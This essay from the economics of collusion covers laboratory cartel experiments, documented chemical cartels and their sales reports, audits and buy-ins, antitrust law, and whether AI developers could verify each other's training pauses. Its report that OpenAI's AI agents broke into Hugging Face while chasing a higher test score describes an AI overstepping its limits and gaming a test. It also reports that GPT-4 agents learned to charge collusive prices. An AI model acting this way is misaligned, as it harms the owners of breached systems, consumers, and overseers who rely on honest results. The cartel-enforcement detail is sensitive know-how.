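Few industries have left records like the bromine letters, so economists usually have to guess from prices who cheated, what the other firms knew and how much they cared about the future. In a laboratory, the experimenter records every choice, decides what each player sees and sets how much future earnings count. Pairs of players repeat a market game, and after each round a computer ends it with a fixed probability. For a player who cares only about expected earnings, the probability that the game continues serves as the discount factor.

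The "firms" are usually two students at separate computers who choose between a low output and a high one. They face the same temptation as Cournot's producers, in a simplified form called a prisoner's dilemma. Collusion means that both choose low output.

### Green and Porter against Rotemberg and Saloner

Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a 2008 conference draft, tested both theories in one experiment. In it, 288 students played in fixed pairs for 33 rounds. Demand in each round was high with probability 0.2, medium with probability 0.6 and low with probability 0.2. Rojas varied what the players knew and used two sets of payoffs, one of which made cheating more tempting.

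| Setting | Known before choosing | Known after the round | Both chose low output, strong temptation | Both chose low output, weak temptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full information (Rotemberg and Saloner) | This round's demand | Partner's output | 51% | 71% |
| Monitoring only | The odds | Partner's output | 59% | 71% |
| Imperfect monitoring (Green and Porter) | The odds | Own profit | 31% | 41% |

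Hiding the partner's output cut collusion by 28 percentage points when the temptation to cheat was strong and by 30 when it was weak. When output was hidden, players could mistake low demand for cheating. Under strong temptation, a player who chose low output and earned 2.10 had faced either low demand with an honest partner or medium demand with a partner who cheated. The probability of earning 2.10 was 20 percent with an honest partner and 60 percent with a cheating one. The player earned 0.60 only if the partner had cheated.

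Telling players the demand in advance did not help them collude, and under strong temptation it reduced collusion. Rojas thought this made sense, because a player who knows demand is booming knows that cheating is most profitable then. He also describes an earlier experiment by Cason and Mason, in which players who could share what they knew about demand usually did so and then produced less. Giving players the same information did not increase collusion.

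The published article, *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (Rojas, 2012), reaches nearly the opposite ranking. It finds that knowing demand in advance may help collusion more than seeing the partner's output, especially once players have experience. So the experiments do not settle which kind of information matters more.

Both versions report less collusion in booms. In the draft's first 25 rounds, with strong temptation and full information, both players chose low output in 43 percent of high-demand rounds, 56 percent of medium-demand rounds and 59 percent of low-demand rounds. Collusion returned to its earlier level soon after each boom. With weak temptation, where the theory predicts full collusion even in booms, the figures were closer, at 67, 73 and 77 percent.

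Rotemberg and Saloner's theory did not strictly require these dips, however. Cheating in a boom gained a player 17. Rojas put the future loss at 15.96, assuming the game could end after any round with probability 0.25. But the players knew that they would play at least 30 rounds. A player who cheated in any of the first 25 would have lost at least 21 in a permanent price war, more than the gain, and five of the six booms came in those rounds. (The draft also gives the chance of ending as 20 percent in one place, which would make the threat of a price war enough to deter cheating in every round.) The players probably reacted more to the size of the temptation than to a calculation about the future. A cartel manager with a large order might do the same, but that is not the model's explanation.

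Green and Porter's prediction did less well. Under imperfect monitoring, restraint did tend to fall after a round of low demand, in four of six cases with strong temptation and in five of six with weak. But a planned price war should end, and these mostly did not. Rojas compared the outcomes with what various rules would predict. The rule "fight forever after a low price" matched 72 percent of outcomes with strong temptation and 62 percent with weak, while a three-round war matched about half. (A 15-round war did nearly as well as a permanent one, and in a game of 33 rounds the two are hard to tell apart.)

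Players also behaved much the same under both sets of payoffs, although if they were indifferent to risk, Green and Porter's scheme could work only under the payoffs with a weak temptation to cheat. Rojas measured the players' attitudes to risk and found that they were averse to it, which would make the scheme possible under both sets.

In theory, a price war should start at the price that appears when demand is low and both players choose low output. The trigger price that best described the players' choices was one step lower. The payoff tables imply that this lower price can occur only if at least one player has chosen high output. Many players therefore seem to have waited for proof of cheating and then never returned to cooperation. If so, their price wars came from real cheating, whereas those in Green and Porter's theory are set off by low demand alone.

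### Noise, leniency and forgiveness

Other experiments varied the amount of noise. As Rojas recounts, Holcomb and Nelson had the experimenter randomly alter the reported output of a player's rival half the time, and found less collusion than with accurate reports. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner’s Dilemma*, also found that noise reduced cooperation. Bereby-Meyer and Roth found the same effect even when players could see each other's moves, so besides hiding cheating, noise makes it harder to learn that cooperation is profitable.

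Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, gave both players the same noisy signal of what they had done. Earnings fell as the signal became noisier. With little noise, players earned less than the theoretical maximum, as one might expect of strangers with many possible equilibria to choose from. With a lot of noise, they earned more than the maximum, so some players must have cooperated when it was not in their self-interest as the theory defines it.

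The rule that best described the play of Aoyagi and Fréchette's players was to cooperate if the latest signal was above a single threshold and punish if it was below. This resembles a trigger price, except that a price war ends as soon as the signal improves instead of after a set number of rounds. It is also much more forgiving than the behaviour Rojas found. One possible reason is that Aoyagi and Fréchette's players, as Rojas points out, never learned their profit in each round, only their total at the end.

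Mistakes in carrying out a decision create a similar problem. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had a computer sometimes carry out the opposite of what a player intended. Players cooperated substantially more where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and in those treatments cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, not retaliating after a partner's first bad move, and many were also forgiving, trying to return to cooperation after a punishment. FORRT's entry on the study in an online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat it, which succeeded.

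Leniency can make cooperation last longer when players make mistakes. Suppose two players both intend to cooperate, but each player's move goes wrong one time in eight. At least one of them then appears to cheat in 23 percent of rounds. If they start a permanent price war after the first bad round, cooperation lasts 4.3 rounds on average. If they wait for two bad rounds in a row, it lasts about 22, and if they wait for three, about 100. But waiting also lets a player cheat occasionally without starting a price war.

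In some theoretical models, cooperation is impossible when each player sees only a private signal. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared perfect monitoring with two kinds of noisy signal, one that both players see and one private to each player. Players sustained cooperation in all three settings. With imperfect monitoring, their strategies were more complex and more lenient, which offset part of the harm from noise.

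Noise also leads people to punish the wrong member, so penalties aimed at one suspect are not necessarily a better answer than leniency. In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017) tested punishment by agreement in groups of six who saw each other's conduct with some noise, and found that it did not promote cooperation.

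### Do faster reactions help?

Players who can see each other's moves cooperate much more when they can react quickly. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea found in 2012 that the median rate of cooperation in a short repeated game was 90 percent when players could change their moves almost continuously, and close to zero when they could move only once. Under Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theorem, very fast reactions should instead destroy collusion when the price is noisy.

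In *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) ran an experiment in which pairs of students each produced 3 or 4 units. The price was 12 minus total output, plus a normally distributed shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. After a fixed cost of 16, each student expected to earn 2 per period if both produced 3, and nothing if both produced 4. If only one produced 4, that student expected to earn 4 and the other to lose 1. The students saw the price but not each other's output.

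Depending on the session, players could change their output every one, two or three periods. The continuation probability was lower when players could move less often, so games averaged ten to twelve periods at every speed. Each student played seven games, each with a new partner.

The incentive constraint is simple here, because a price war earns the firms nothing and cheating doubles a firm's profit until its partner reacts. Let G be the chance that the average price stays above the trigger when both firms produce 3, and G′ the chance when one produces 4. Collusion is possible only if

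δ(2G − G′) ≥ 1.

The table's third column gives the largest value any trigger price can achieve. The next two give the share of choices that were low output. The last gives the average number of periods before collusion first broke down when players could talk.

| Output can change every | δ | Best value of δ(2G − G′) | Low output, no talk | Low output, with talk | Periods of initial collusion, with talk |
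| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 period | 0.90 | 0.994 | 28% | 70% | 2.9 |
| 2 periods | 0.82 | 1.005 | 24% | 74% | 5.9 |
| 3 periods | 0.74 | 0.979 | 23% | 66% | 3.1 |

Only the middle speed allows collusion, for the reasons Sannikov and Skrzypacz gave.

When players could not communicate, the experiment did not support the theory. They chose low output about a quarter of the time at every speed, with no significant differences between speeds. Collusion rarely began, and it became rarer as players gained experience. Players who had chosen low output tended to raise it after a low price, and they did not return to low output after a high one. However, these results do not contradict the theory, which says only that collusion is possible at the middle speed, not that two strangers will manage to coordinate on it.

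*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo 2012), an earlier version, looked more favourable. In its six sessions, the fastest players colluded most at first, but their cooperation declined from game to game. Cooperation also declined among the slowest players and held steady at the middle speed. This pattern does not appear in the 2019 article, which has nine sessions without communication. Both versions show that the large benefit of speed that Friedman and Oprea found disappears when players see only a noisy price.

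The values in the third column differ from 1 by between half a percent and two percent, so the incentives at the three speeds were almost the same. Bigoni and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may have been too small to produce strong effects. Speed might matter much more where it changes the incentives as sharply as in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's example.

### What changes when players can talk

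Bigoni and colleagues then let each pair exchange typed messages for two minutes before every game. The share of low-output choices rose to about 70 percent, almost three times as high as before. It rose at all three speeds, including the two at which self-interested players should not be able to collude.

Speed now seemed to matter a little. Initial collusion lasted about twice as long at the middle speed as at the other two, but by chance games at the middle speed also ran longer. After adjusting for this, Bigoni and colleagues still found that the rate of low output was 11 to 13 percentage points higher at the middle speed. The difference in how long initial collusion lasted shrank, and it was no longer significant between the middle and fastest speeds.

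The messages suggest that the players understood their problem. More than 90 percent of the 504 chats contained an agreement on what to produce. At the fastest speed, where a single bad price could start a price war, 40 percent of chats contained threats, about twice the share at the other speeds. Players asked each other not to overreact in 18 percent of chats at the fastest speed, 10 percent at the middle speed and 5 percent at the slowest. One player wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". At the two faster speeds, pairs that discussed leniency colluded for longer, but this may be because pairs already inclined to trust each other were more likely to discuss it.

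These results fit those of Cooper and Kühn, whose players could see each other's moves. They also suggest that talk does more than help players pick an equilibrium, because it helped even where no collusive equilibrium existed. People dislike breaking promises, even to strangers who will never learn their identity.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to companies. A student who kept a promise in this experiment gave up a few euros at most, while a sales manager who keeps one may lose a bonus. The lysine and sugar producers talked regularly and still cheated. On the other hand, cartel members know each other and can meet again after a bad month, while the pairs in the experiment could talk only before the first price appeared. The result most likely to hold outside the laboratory is that talk mattered far more than speed. This supports the antitrust practice of pursuing firms that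 communicate and mostly leaving the others alone.

### Software that sets the prices

Researchers can run a pricing program millions of times. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello did this with Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the long-run profit of each possible action in each situation. Each program begins by trying actions largely at random, then increasingly chooses those that have earned the most. Nobody instructs the programs to collude, and they cannot exchange messages.

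In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), each pricing program had access to its rival's last price. The programs settled on prices that raised their profits above the one-shot level by roughly 70 to 90 percent of the difference between one-shot and monopoly profits. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high price over several periods. This is collusion with temporary punishment, much as the theory describes it under perfect monitoring.

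*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021) studied programs that could not observe a rival's conduct. Calvano and his co-authors adapted Green and Porter's market, and the programs still learned to collude if they had enough time. Low prices set off price wars that were fierce at first and then faded, whether the cause was cheating or a bad demand shock. The programs therefore arrived by trial and error at something close to Green and Porter's equilibrium, including price wars when no one had cheated. Rojas's students had mostly failed to do so.

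But these programs take hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. At one price change a minute, 500,000 periods would take almost a year, during which each firm would have to accept many random prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) that prices were much lower when programs also calculated what they would have earned at the prices they did not charge. A firm that wanted good results quickly would have reason to use that kind of program.

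Language models do not need this long training, because they start with general knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer instructed competing agents built on GPT-4 to pursue long-run profit. Within a few hundred periods the agents were charging more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much more they charged. Agents told that undercutting a rival usually increases sales set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The agents' written plans mentioned the risk of a price war.

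Each agent in these experiments received its rival's past prices, so the experiments test the basic model with perfect monitoring. They do not show how an agent would respond to a month of low sales if it could not see its rival's price. It might attribute the low sales to weak demand, as a lenient player would, or retaliate at once, and its choice could well depend on its instructions.

The best-known evidence from a real market also comes from one with visible prices, German retail petrol, where stations must report price changes to a public database. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found that, in areas with two competing stations, margins rose only where both had apparently adopted pricing software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, because no public record listed which stations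 used the software.

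## How cartels caught cheats: sales reports, audits and compensation

Companies that sell chemicals to other companies usually cannot see their rivals' sales or the prices their rivals negotiate privately with each buyer. Many such companies have nevertheless kept cartels going for years. The records of prosecuted cartels show that members agreed on sales quotas, told each other how much they had sold, and made members that oversold compensate the rest, rather than relying mainly on price wars.

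*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes several of these cases, mostly from decisions by the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law.

### The lysine cartel

In the early 1990s the five main producers of lysine, a feed additive, formed a worldwide cartel that lasted until mid-1995. In July 1992 they agreed to raise the price to $1.05 a pound by the end of September and $1.20 by the end of December. A target price is hard to enforce when nobody can see actual prices, and prices in Europe fell short of the target.

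They also had to divide the market. Ajinomoto and Sewon wanted each company to have its own territory. Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) wanted sales quotas and got its way. The table gives the quotas for 1992 in tons, with each company's share of the total:

| Company | World quota | Share of world total | European quota | Share of European total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ajinomoto | 73,500 | 40% | 34,000 | 52% |
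| ADM | 48,000 | 26% | 5,000 | 8% |
| Kyowa | 37,000 | 20% | 8,000 | 12% |
| Sewon | 20,500 | 11% | 13,500 | 21% |
| Cheil | 6,000 | 3% | 5,000 | 8% |

Territories would have been easier to police than quotas. A company can exceed a quota by luck, but if it may not bid for another's customers, a single sale to one of them proves that it cheated. In the 2007 version of *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz call it an open question why cartels use quotas. The lysine cartel may have used them because ADM did not want to be shut out of any region.

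Quotas also made price cuts by other members less alarming. American investigators videotaped a meeting in March 1994 at which Terrance Wilson of ADM said that if he could be sure of selling 67,000 tons that year, ADM would charge the agreed prices. He told the others, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for." The following January his colleague Mark Whitacre reported sales of 68,334 tons, about 2 percent above that figure.

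Each company phoned or mailed its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who compiled a "scorecard" that members received at their quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less, which the members called "guaranteed buy-ins". According to Harrington, they enforced the quotas quarterly, although they reported sales every month.

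Bernheim and Madsen found that the producers did not punish undercutting. This is compatible with the buy-ins, which settled differences in sales volume and did not penalise low prices as such.

### Citric acid, vitamins and steel

The five largest producers of citric acid, which is used in food, drinks and cleaning products, ran a similar cartel from early 1991 to mid-1995. They made about 60 percent of world output. Each was allotted a share of the group's sales based on its average over the previous three years, ranging from 32 percent for Haarmann and Reimer to 5 percent for Cerestar. Four of them sent monthly sales figures to an executive at the fifth, the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, who added his own company's sales and phoned the results back.

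A producer that exceeded its share in one year had to buy from the others in the next. In November 1991 the members calculated that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM, and it seems to have done so. Each company's production stayed close to the plan.

| Cartel | Quota | Reports | What a member that oversold had to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lysine, 1992–95 | Tons per company | Monthly, to a manager at Ajinomoto | Buy from members below quota |
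| Citric acid, 1991–95 | Share of the group's sales | Monthly, to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche | Buy from members below quota in the following year |
| Vitamins A and E, 1989–99 | Market shares | Compared with quotas at quarterly meetings | Compensate the others, partly through purchases |
| International Steel Agreement, 1926 | Share of output per country | Monthly output | Pay $4 for each excess ton |

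The steel agreement was unusually precise because it was a written contract. A common fund collected a fine of $4 for each ton a country produced over its quota and paid $2 for each ton under. If total output matched the total quota, the excess tons equalled the missing ones, so the fund kept half of what it collected.

The procedure hardly changed in 70 years. Members set quotas, reported their sales or output at fixed intervals, sometimes had someone check the reports, and settled the differences. The records contain much less about what would happen if a member refused to pay, and even the steel agreement had no clause for this. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume everyone understood that a refusal might end the cartel.

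### How members lied and how the others checked

A cartel member that must compensate the others for selling over its quota has a reason to under-report its sales. Cheil told the European Commission that it had given the other lysine producers "misleading" figures. Mimoto, who tracked sales for the whole cartel, worked for Ajinomoto, which hid 3,500 tons of its own sales, nearly 5 percent of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors. An internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business."

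The citric acid cartel had a similar weakness, since Hoffmann-La Roche saw the other members' reports before it submitted its own. The members had independent Swiss auditors check the reports for false figures. Auditors can catch exaggerated sales by checking invoices, but hidden sales are harder to find because no document proves that a company has reported everything.

Not everybody lied. In carbonless paper, the Commission compared the figures that members had exchanged with their real sales and found them accurate.

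American sugar refiners of the late 1920s and 1930s monitored conduct instead of sales. Their trade association, the Sugar Institute, enforced a "Code of Ethics" that standardised the terms of trade, so that a secret discount would stand out. According to Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, the Institute never set prices, output quotas or market shares.

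Genesove and Mullin found that the refiners used their weekly meetings to decide whether a member had broken the rules. A refiner that planned something unusual could also explain it beforehand, so that the others did not mistake it for cheating. In Green and Porter's trigger-price model, firms start a price war when the price falls below the trigger, whereas the refiners first asked what had happened. The bromine producers also communicated, ending two price wars by letter, but only after the fighting had started.

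An association has less power to investigate than a company's head office, which can inspect its own divisions' books. Some refiners cheated, but the others seldom retaliated on a large scale.

### Why a general price war is a poor response to lopsided sales

Harrington and Skrzypacz found that if a cartel's members see each other's sales but not each other's prices, as the railroads and the lysine producers did, they cannot collude by punishing everyone alike. This is surprising, since lopsided sales look like good evidence of cheating.

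Suppose two firms, each with a cost of 5 per unit, serve ten buyers a month, and each buyer takes one unit. At equal prices a buyer is equally likely to choose either firm. Each 1 that a firm cuts below its rival's price raises its chance of winning each buyer by ten percentage points. In the one-shot equilibrium both firms charge 10 and earn 25 a month on average. They agree to charge 14, which earns them 45 each. A firm that secretly charges 12 wins seven buyers on average and earns 49.

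The firms might agree to start a permanent price war whenever one of them wins eight or more buyers. This happens by chance in 10.9 percent of months. If one firm charges 12, it happens in 38 percent of months, so a large price cut is unprofitable.

But if a firm charges 13.90, its chance of winning at least eight buyers rises from 5.5 to 6.2 percent, while its rival's falls from 5.5 to 4.8 percent. The chance of a war therefore barely changes. The price cut earns the firm an extra 0.39 a month, and the added risk of war costs it at most 0.13, however patient it is.

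Each firm therefore cuts its price slightly. The same argument applies at any common price above 10, so the agreement unravels until firms charge the one-shot price. A different threshold would not help, because a small price cut raises the chance of a lopsided result in the cheat's favour by as much as it lowers the chance of one in its rival's favour.

The proof assumes that total demand does not depend on price. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this is roughly true of lysine and vitamins, which make up a tiny part of the cost of animal feed. The firms can sustain a little collusion if demand responds slightly to price. The proof also assumes that a small price cut wins only a few more buyers. If the smallest discount attracted every buyer, one firm making all ten sales would be good evidence of cheating, because that would happen by chance only once in 512 months on average.

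### A payment that removes the gain from overselling

The sales figures are useful because they show which firm sold too much. A market price that depends only on total output does not show this, so payments based on it fail. Suppose each firm pays its partner 2 for every unit it sells. If both charge 14, each expects to pay 10 and receive 10. The table shows what a firm earns on average if its partner charges 14.

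| Price charged | Buyers won | Profit before payments | Net payment received | Profit after payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15.00 | 4.0 | 40.00 | 4.00 | 44.00 |
| 14.00 | 5.0 | 45.00 | 0 | 45.00 |
| 13.90 | 5.1 | 45.39 | −0.40 | 44.99 |
| 13.00 | 6.0 | 48.00 | −4.00 | 44.00 |
| 12.00 | 7.0 | 49.00 | −8.00 | 41.00 |

An extra sale costs the firm 4, because it pays 2 and loses the 2 its partner would have paid. The firm therefore behaves as if its cost were 9 instead of 5, and two firms with a cost of 9 would charge 14 in a one-shot equilibrium. If each of n firms pays z per unit, shared equally among the others, an extra sale adds z × n/(n − 1) to a firm's cost. The cartel can support a higher price by raising z.

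False alarms are still common. The two firms win exactly five buyers each in only a quarter of months, and in the rest one firm pays the other although neither cheated. But the payments stay inside the cartel and even out over time, whereas a price war reduces both firms' profits.

A firm that owes money will pay only if it prefers that to ending the cartel. The most it can owe in a month is 20, and the cartel earns it an extra 20 a month, so it pays if its discount factor is at least 1/2.

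A guaranteed buy-in works like a payment as long as the price of the purchased goods is above their cost. In the example, a firm that sold seven units would buy two from its partner, saving the 5 that each would have cost to make. The price between the two firms has to be 9 to match a payment of 4 per excess unit. At the market price of 14, the payment would be too large. A firm could then charge customers 16, sell them only three units, make 18 on sales to its partner and earn 51 in total. No record shows what price real cartels used for these purchases, so we can't check how well they set it.

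### Why members might report honestly

These payments depend on figures that the firms supply themselves. In the example, a firm that sells seven units and reports six saves 2.

If everyone knows that the market takes ten units a month, it is easy to deter a firm from leaving a sale out of its report. The reports would add up to nine, so the firms would know that somebody had lied and could punish the lie with a price war, even without knowing who told it. If every firm reports honestly, the total is always ten and no price war starts.

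Total demand is usually uncertain, however, so a low reported total may just mean a slow month. Harrington and Skrzypacz therefore make the cartel more likely to break down the lower the reported total is. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 units, and the discount factor is 0.99 per month. If each unit by which the reported total falls short of 12 adds 0.13 percentage points to the chance of a permanent price war, a firm that hides a sale loses as much as it saves in compensation. Exaggerating sales does not help either, since a reported total above 12 must be false.

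When the firms report honestly, the war starts on average once in about 400 months. Even at that rate, a permanent war costs them 20 percent of their gain from collusion. More patient firms can use a smaller threat, but this does not reduce the share they lose.

Bad luck can therefore still set off a price war in the cartel, as in Green and Porter's model. The threat of a war now deters firms from misreporting their sales, and the compensation payments sustain the high prices.

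The scheme fails if demand is too unpredictable, because honest firms would then trigger too many price wars. If all levels of demand in a range are equally likely, the highest must be less than n/(n − 2) times the lowest, where n is the number of firms. The ratio must therefore be below 3 for three firms and below 1.67 for five, the number in the lysine and citric acid cartels. This limit applies only to unexpected changes in demand, since members can allow for growth and seasonal changes that everyone foresees. Harrington and Skrzypacz think most cartels sell commodities whose demand is steady enough.

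Cartels also need to know their members' costs to set the right payment. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) proposes a scheme without this requirement. It penalises a firm when the other members report low profits, on the reasoning that cheating matters to the cartel only because it hurts them. A firm gains nothing by hiding its own sales, because its payment does not depend on them. The scheme ignores any profit above a target, so a month of strong demand can hide a price cut, but Chan and Zhang show that the scheme can still deter cheating.

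The citric acid buy-backs fit both theories, since one member's excess sales usually accompanied another's shortfall. In both theories, members report truthfully, so neither allows for Ajinomoto hiding thousands of tons. A company that does this has either misjudged the risk or belongs to a cartel whose threat of punishment is too weak.

### Why talk can help even without payments

Awaya and Krishna's *On Communication and Collusion* explains how sales reports can deter cheating in Stigler's market even when nobody can verify them and firms don't pay each other. Firms that charge the same price tend to have good and bad months together. A firm that secretly cuts its price breaks this link, so it can no longer predict what its rival will report.

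Suppose half of all months are busy and half are slow. If both firms charge the agreed price, each can tell from its own sales which kind of month it was, and is right 95 percent of the time. They report "busy" or "slow" simultaneously and start a price war if the reports disagree, which they do in 9.5 percent of months. A firm that undercuts its rival sells a lot every month, so it learns nothing about its rival's sales from its own. It has to guess what its rival will report, and the reports disagree half the time.

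Each firm sees only its own sales, so firms must exchange reports to compare them. A firm that charged the agreed price has no reason to lie in its report, because its true sales figure is also its best guess of the figure the other firm will report.

The order of reporting matters, because Hoffmann-La Roche's executive heard the other four figures first and could have adjusted his own to fit them. The argument is also weaker where price cuts have little effect on the link between the firms' sales. It cannot fully explain why talking helps, because students in the laboratory colluded more after talking even though they exchanged no reports during the game.

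### How much monitoring contributed to success

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many cartel studies and found that successful cartels invest in monitoring in addition to punishing members afterwards. Members report regularly to each other or to a third party, or all sell through a joint agency. In many cartels, including the lysine cartel, senior executives set the policy and lower-level managers did the routine checking and bargaining.

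Cartels took time to build such organisations, learning about their rivals and customers and adjusting their rules. In some industries, each new cartel lasted longer than the one before. In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades.

Cheating and poor monitoring ended some cartels, but new competitors and disputes over the terms of the agreement ended more. Monitoring could still have been important, because cartels that monitored badly may have failed so early that few records survive, and cartels that lasted had more time to run into other problems.

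Formal monitoring is probably less common among cartels in general than among prosecuted ones, because a cartel that keeps monthly spreadsheets leaves more evidence for prosecutors to find than one that runs on trust. It is also hard to tell whether reports and buy-ins made these cartels succeed or whether members that already trusted each other were more willing to adopt these practices.

### What competition law forbids

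In the United States and the European Union, companies may not agree on prices or sales quotas, even if the agreement fails. Exchanging information is less clearly illegal. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that companies can have honest reasons to compare figures, for example to judge their own managers' performance. They suggest asking whether buyers can see the information too, and whether it concerns past sales or future plans. Industry totals are usually enough for honest purposes.

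Authorities can object to an exchange of individual firms' figures even if they cannot prove price fixing. In the UK Tractors case of 1992, the European Commission banned tractor suppliers from sharing detailed data on each other's sales. Overgaard and Møllgaard discuss the case under the heading "Information exchange IS collusion". In the Sugar Institute case of 1936, the US Supreme Court objected to the steps refiners took to make each other stick to the prices they had announced in advance, but not to the announcements themselves.

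Industry totals do not show which company oversold, so members cannot use them to decide who owes compensation. They may still help an illegal cartel check whether its members' secret reports add up, if they come from a reliable outside source such as customs statistics. Totals that an association compiles from the members' own reports would not work for this check, because they would repeat any false figures.

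No court will enforce the compensation, so the other members can punish a firm that refuses to pay only by ending or suspending the cartel. Good monitoring also leaves evidence such as scorecards, audit papers and internal memos. Harrington and Skrzypacz know of no documented case in which a purely American cartel used an independent auditor.

Purchases between members were a safer way to pay compensation, because competing producers in these industries often bought from each other anyway. Settling accounts less often may also have reduced the risk. In the two-firm example, random variation alone would require the firms to transfer about 15 units a year if they settled monthly, but only about 4 if they settled annually, because most monthly differences cancel out.

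Harrington and Skrzypacz advise authorities to look for competitors sharing sales reports, companies with high sales buying from or paying companies with low sales, and occasional price wars. Each can have an innocent explanation, but the theory predicts all three for a cartel that cannot see its members' prices.

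## What AI developers can see of each other's training runs

The lysine producers could settle accounts because they knew roughly what each company had sold. AI developers that agreed to slow down would know less about each other. They would most want to limit training runs, the computations lasting weeks or months in which a developer builds an AI model from data. These take place in data centres that rivals cannot enter. If the developers agreed to pause, each would have to judge from outside whether the others had stopped.

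Cartel members hold back to raise prices, while AI developers would do so mainly to avoid a disaster or to give safety research time to catch up. A developer that cheated would share in the extra danger, but it could also gain a lead over rivals that complied. The agreement would therefore need to satisfy an incentive constraint, as a cartel's does.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* before asking why coordination is so hard.

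A month later Anthropic loosened a promise in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

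An Anthropic employee who took much of the responsibility for the change defended it in a blog post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. One commenter on the post thought it would be "kinda weird" if an earlier promise to delay when necessary had meant "unless others are not delaying". So readers were unsure what would count as breaking even a single company's published promise.

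A promise of this kind also requires the company to estimate its lead. If Anthropic underestimates its lead, it may keep training when the lead is large enough for it to stop, and rivals that see it training may conclude that restraint is pointless.

In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI later explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI paused because of its own accidents,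 not because rivals had agreed to do the same. Outsiders know about these pauses mainly because OpenAI announced them.

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The lack of such tools was a reason some had opposed a slowdown. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that until the Hugging Face breach he would have rejected forcing developers to slow down, partly because the tools for doing so "are not good".

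Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that critics warned government intervention could mainly protect the established firms and their profits. An agreement among the leading firms to restrict what they produce resembles a cartel, whatever its purpose.

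### Signs of training, and how late they come

Outsiders can observe several things related to training. The timings in this table are rough judgements, based partly on the cases below.

| Sign | When outsiders see it | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release of a stronger model | Often months after training ends | Training done before the agreement, or better methods |
| Benchmark scores | Usually with the release | More computing per answer, or better software around the model |
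| New data centres and chip purchases | Often before training starts | Serving customers, small experiments, another tenant |
| Company disclosures | When the company or the law chooses | Omissions and flattering definitions |
| Leaks to journalists | Anywhere from months before a release to never | Rumours and abandoned projects |
| Staff who change employer | When they leave, and only up to that date | Secrecy duties, or knowledge of only one project |

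A release is the clearest sign of a rival's training run, but it comes late. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed that it had finished training the model the previous August. Microsoft then revealed that its Bing search engine had been running an early version for five weeks, which meant that many people had already used the model without knowing it.

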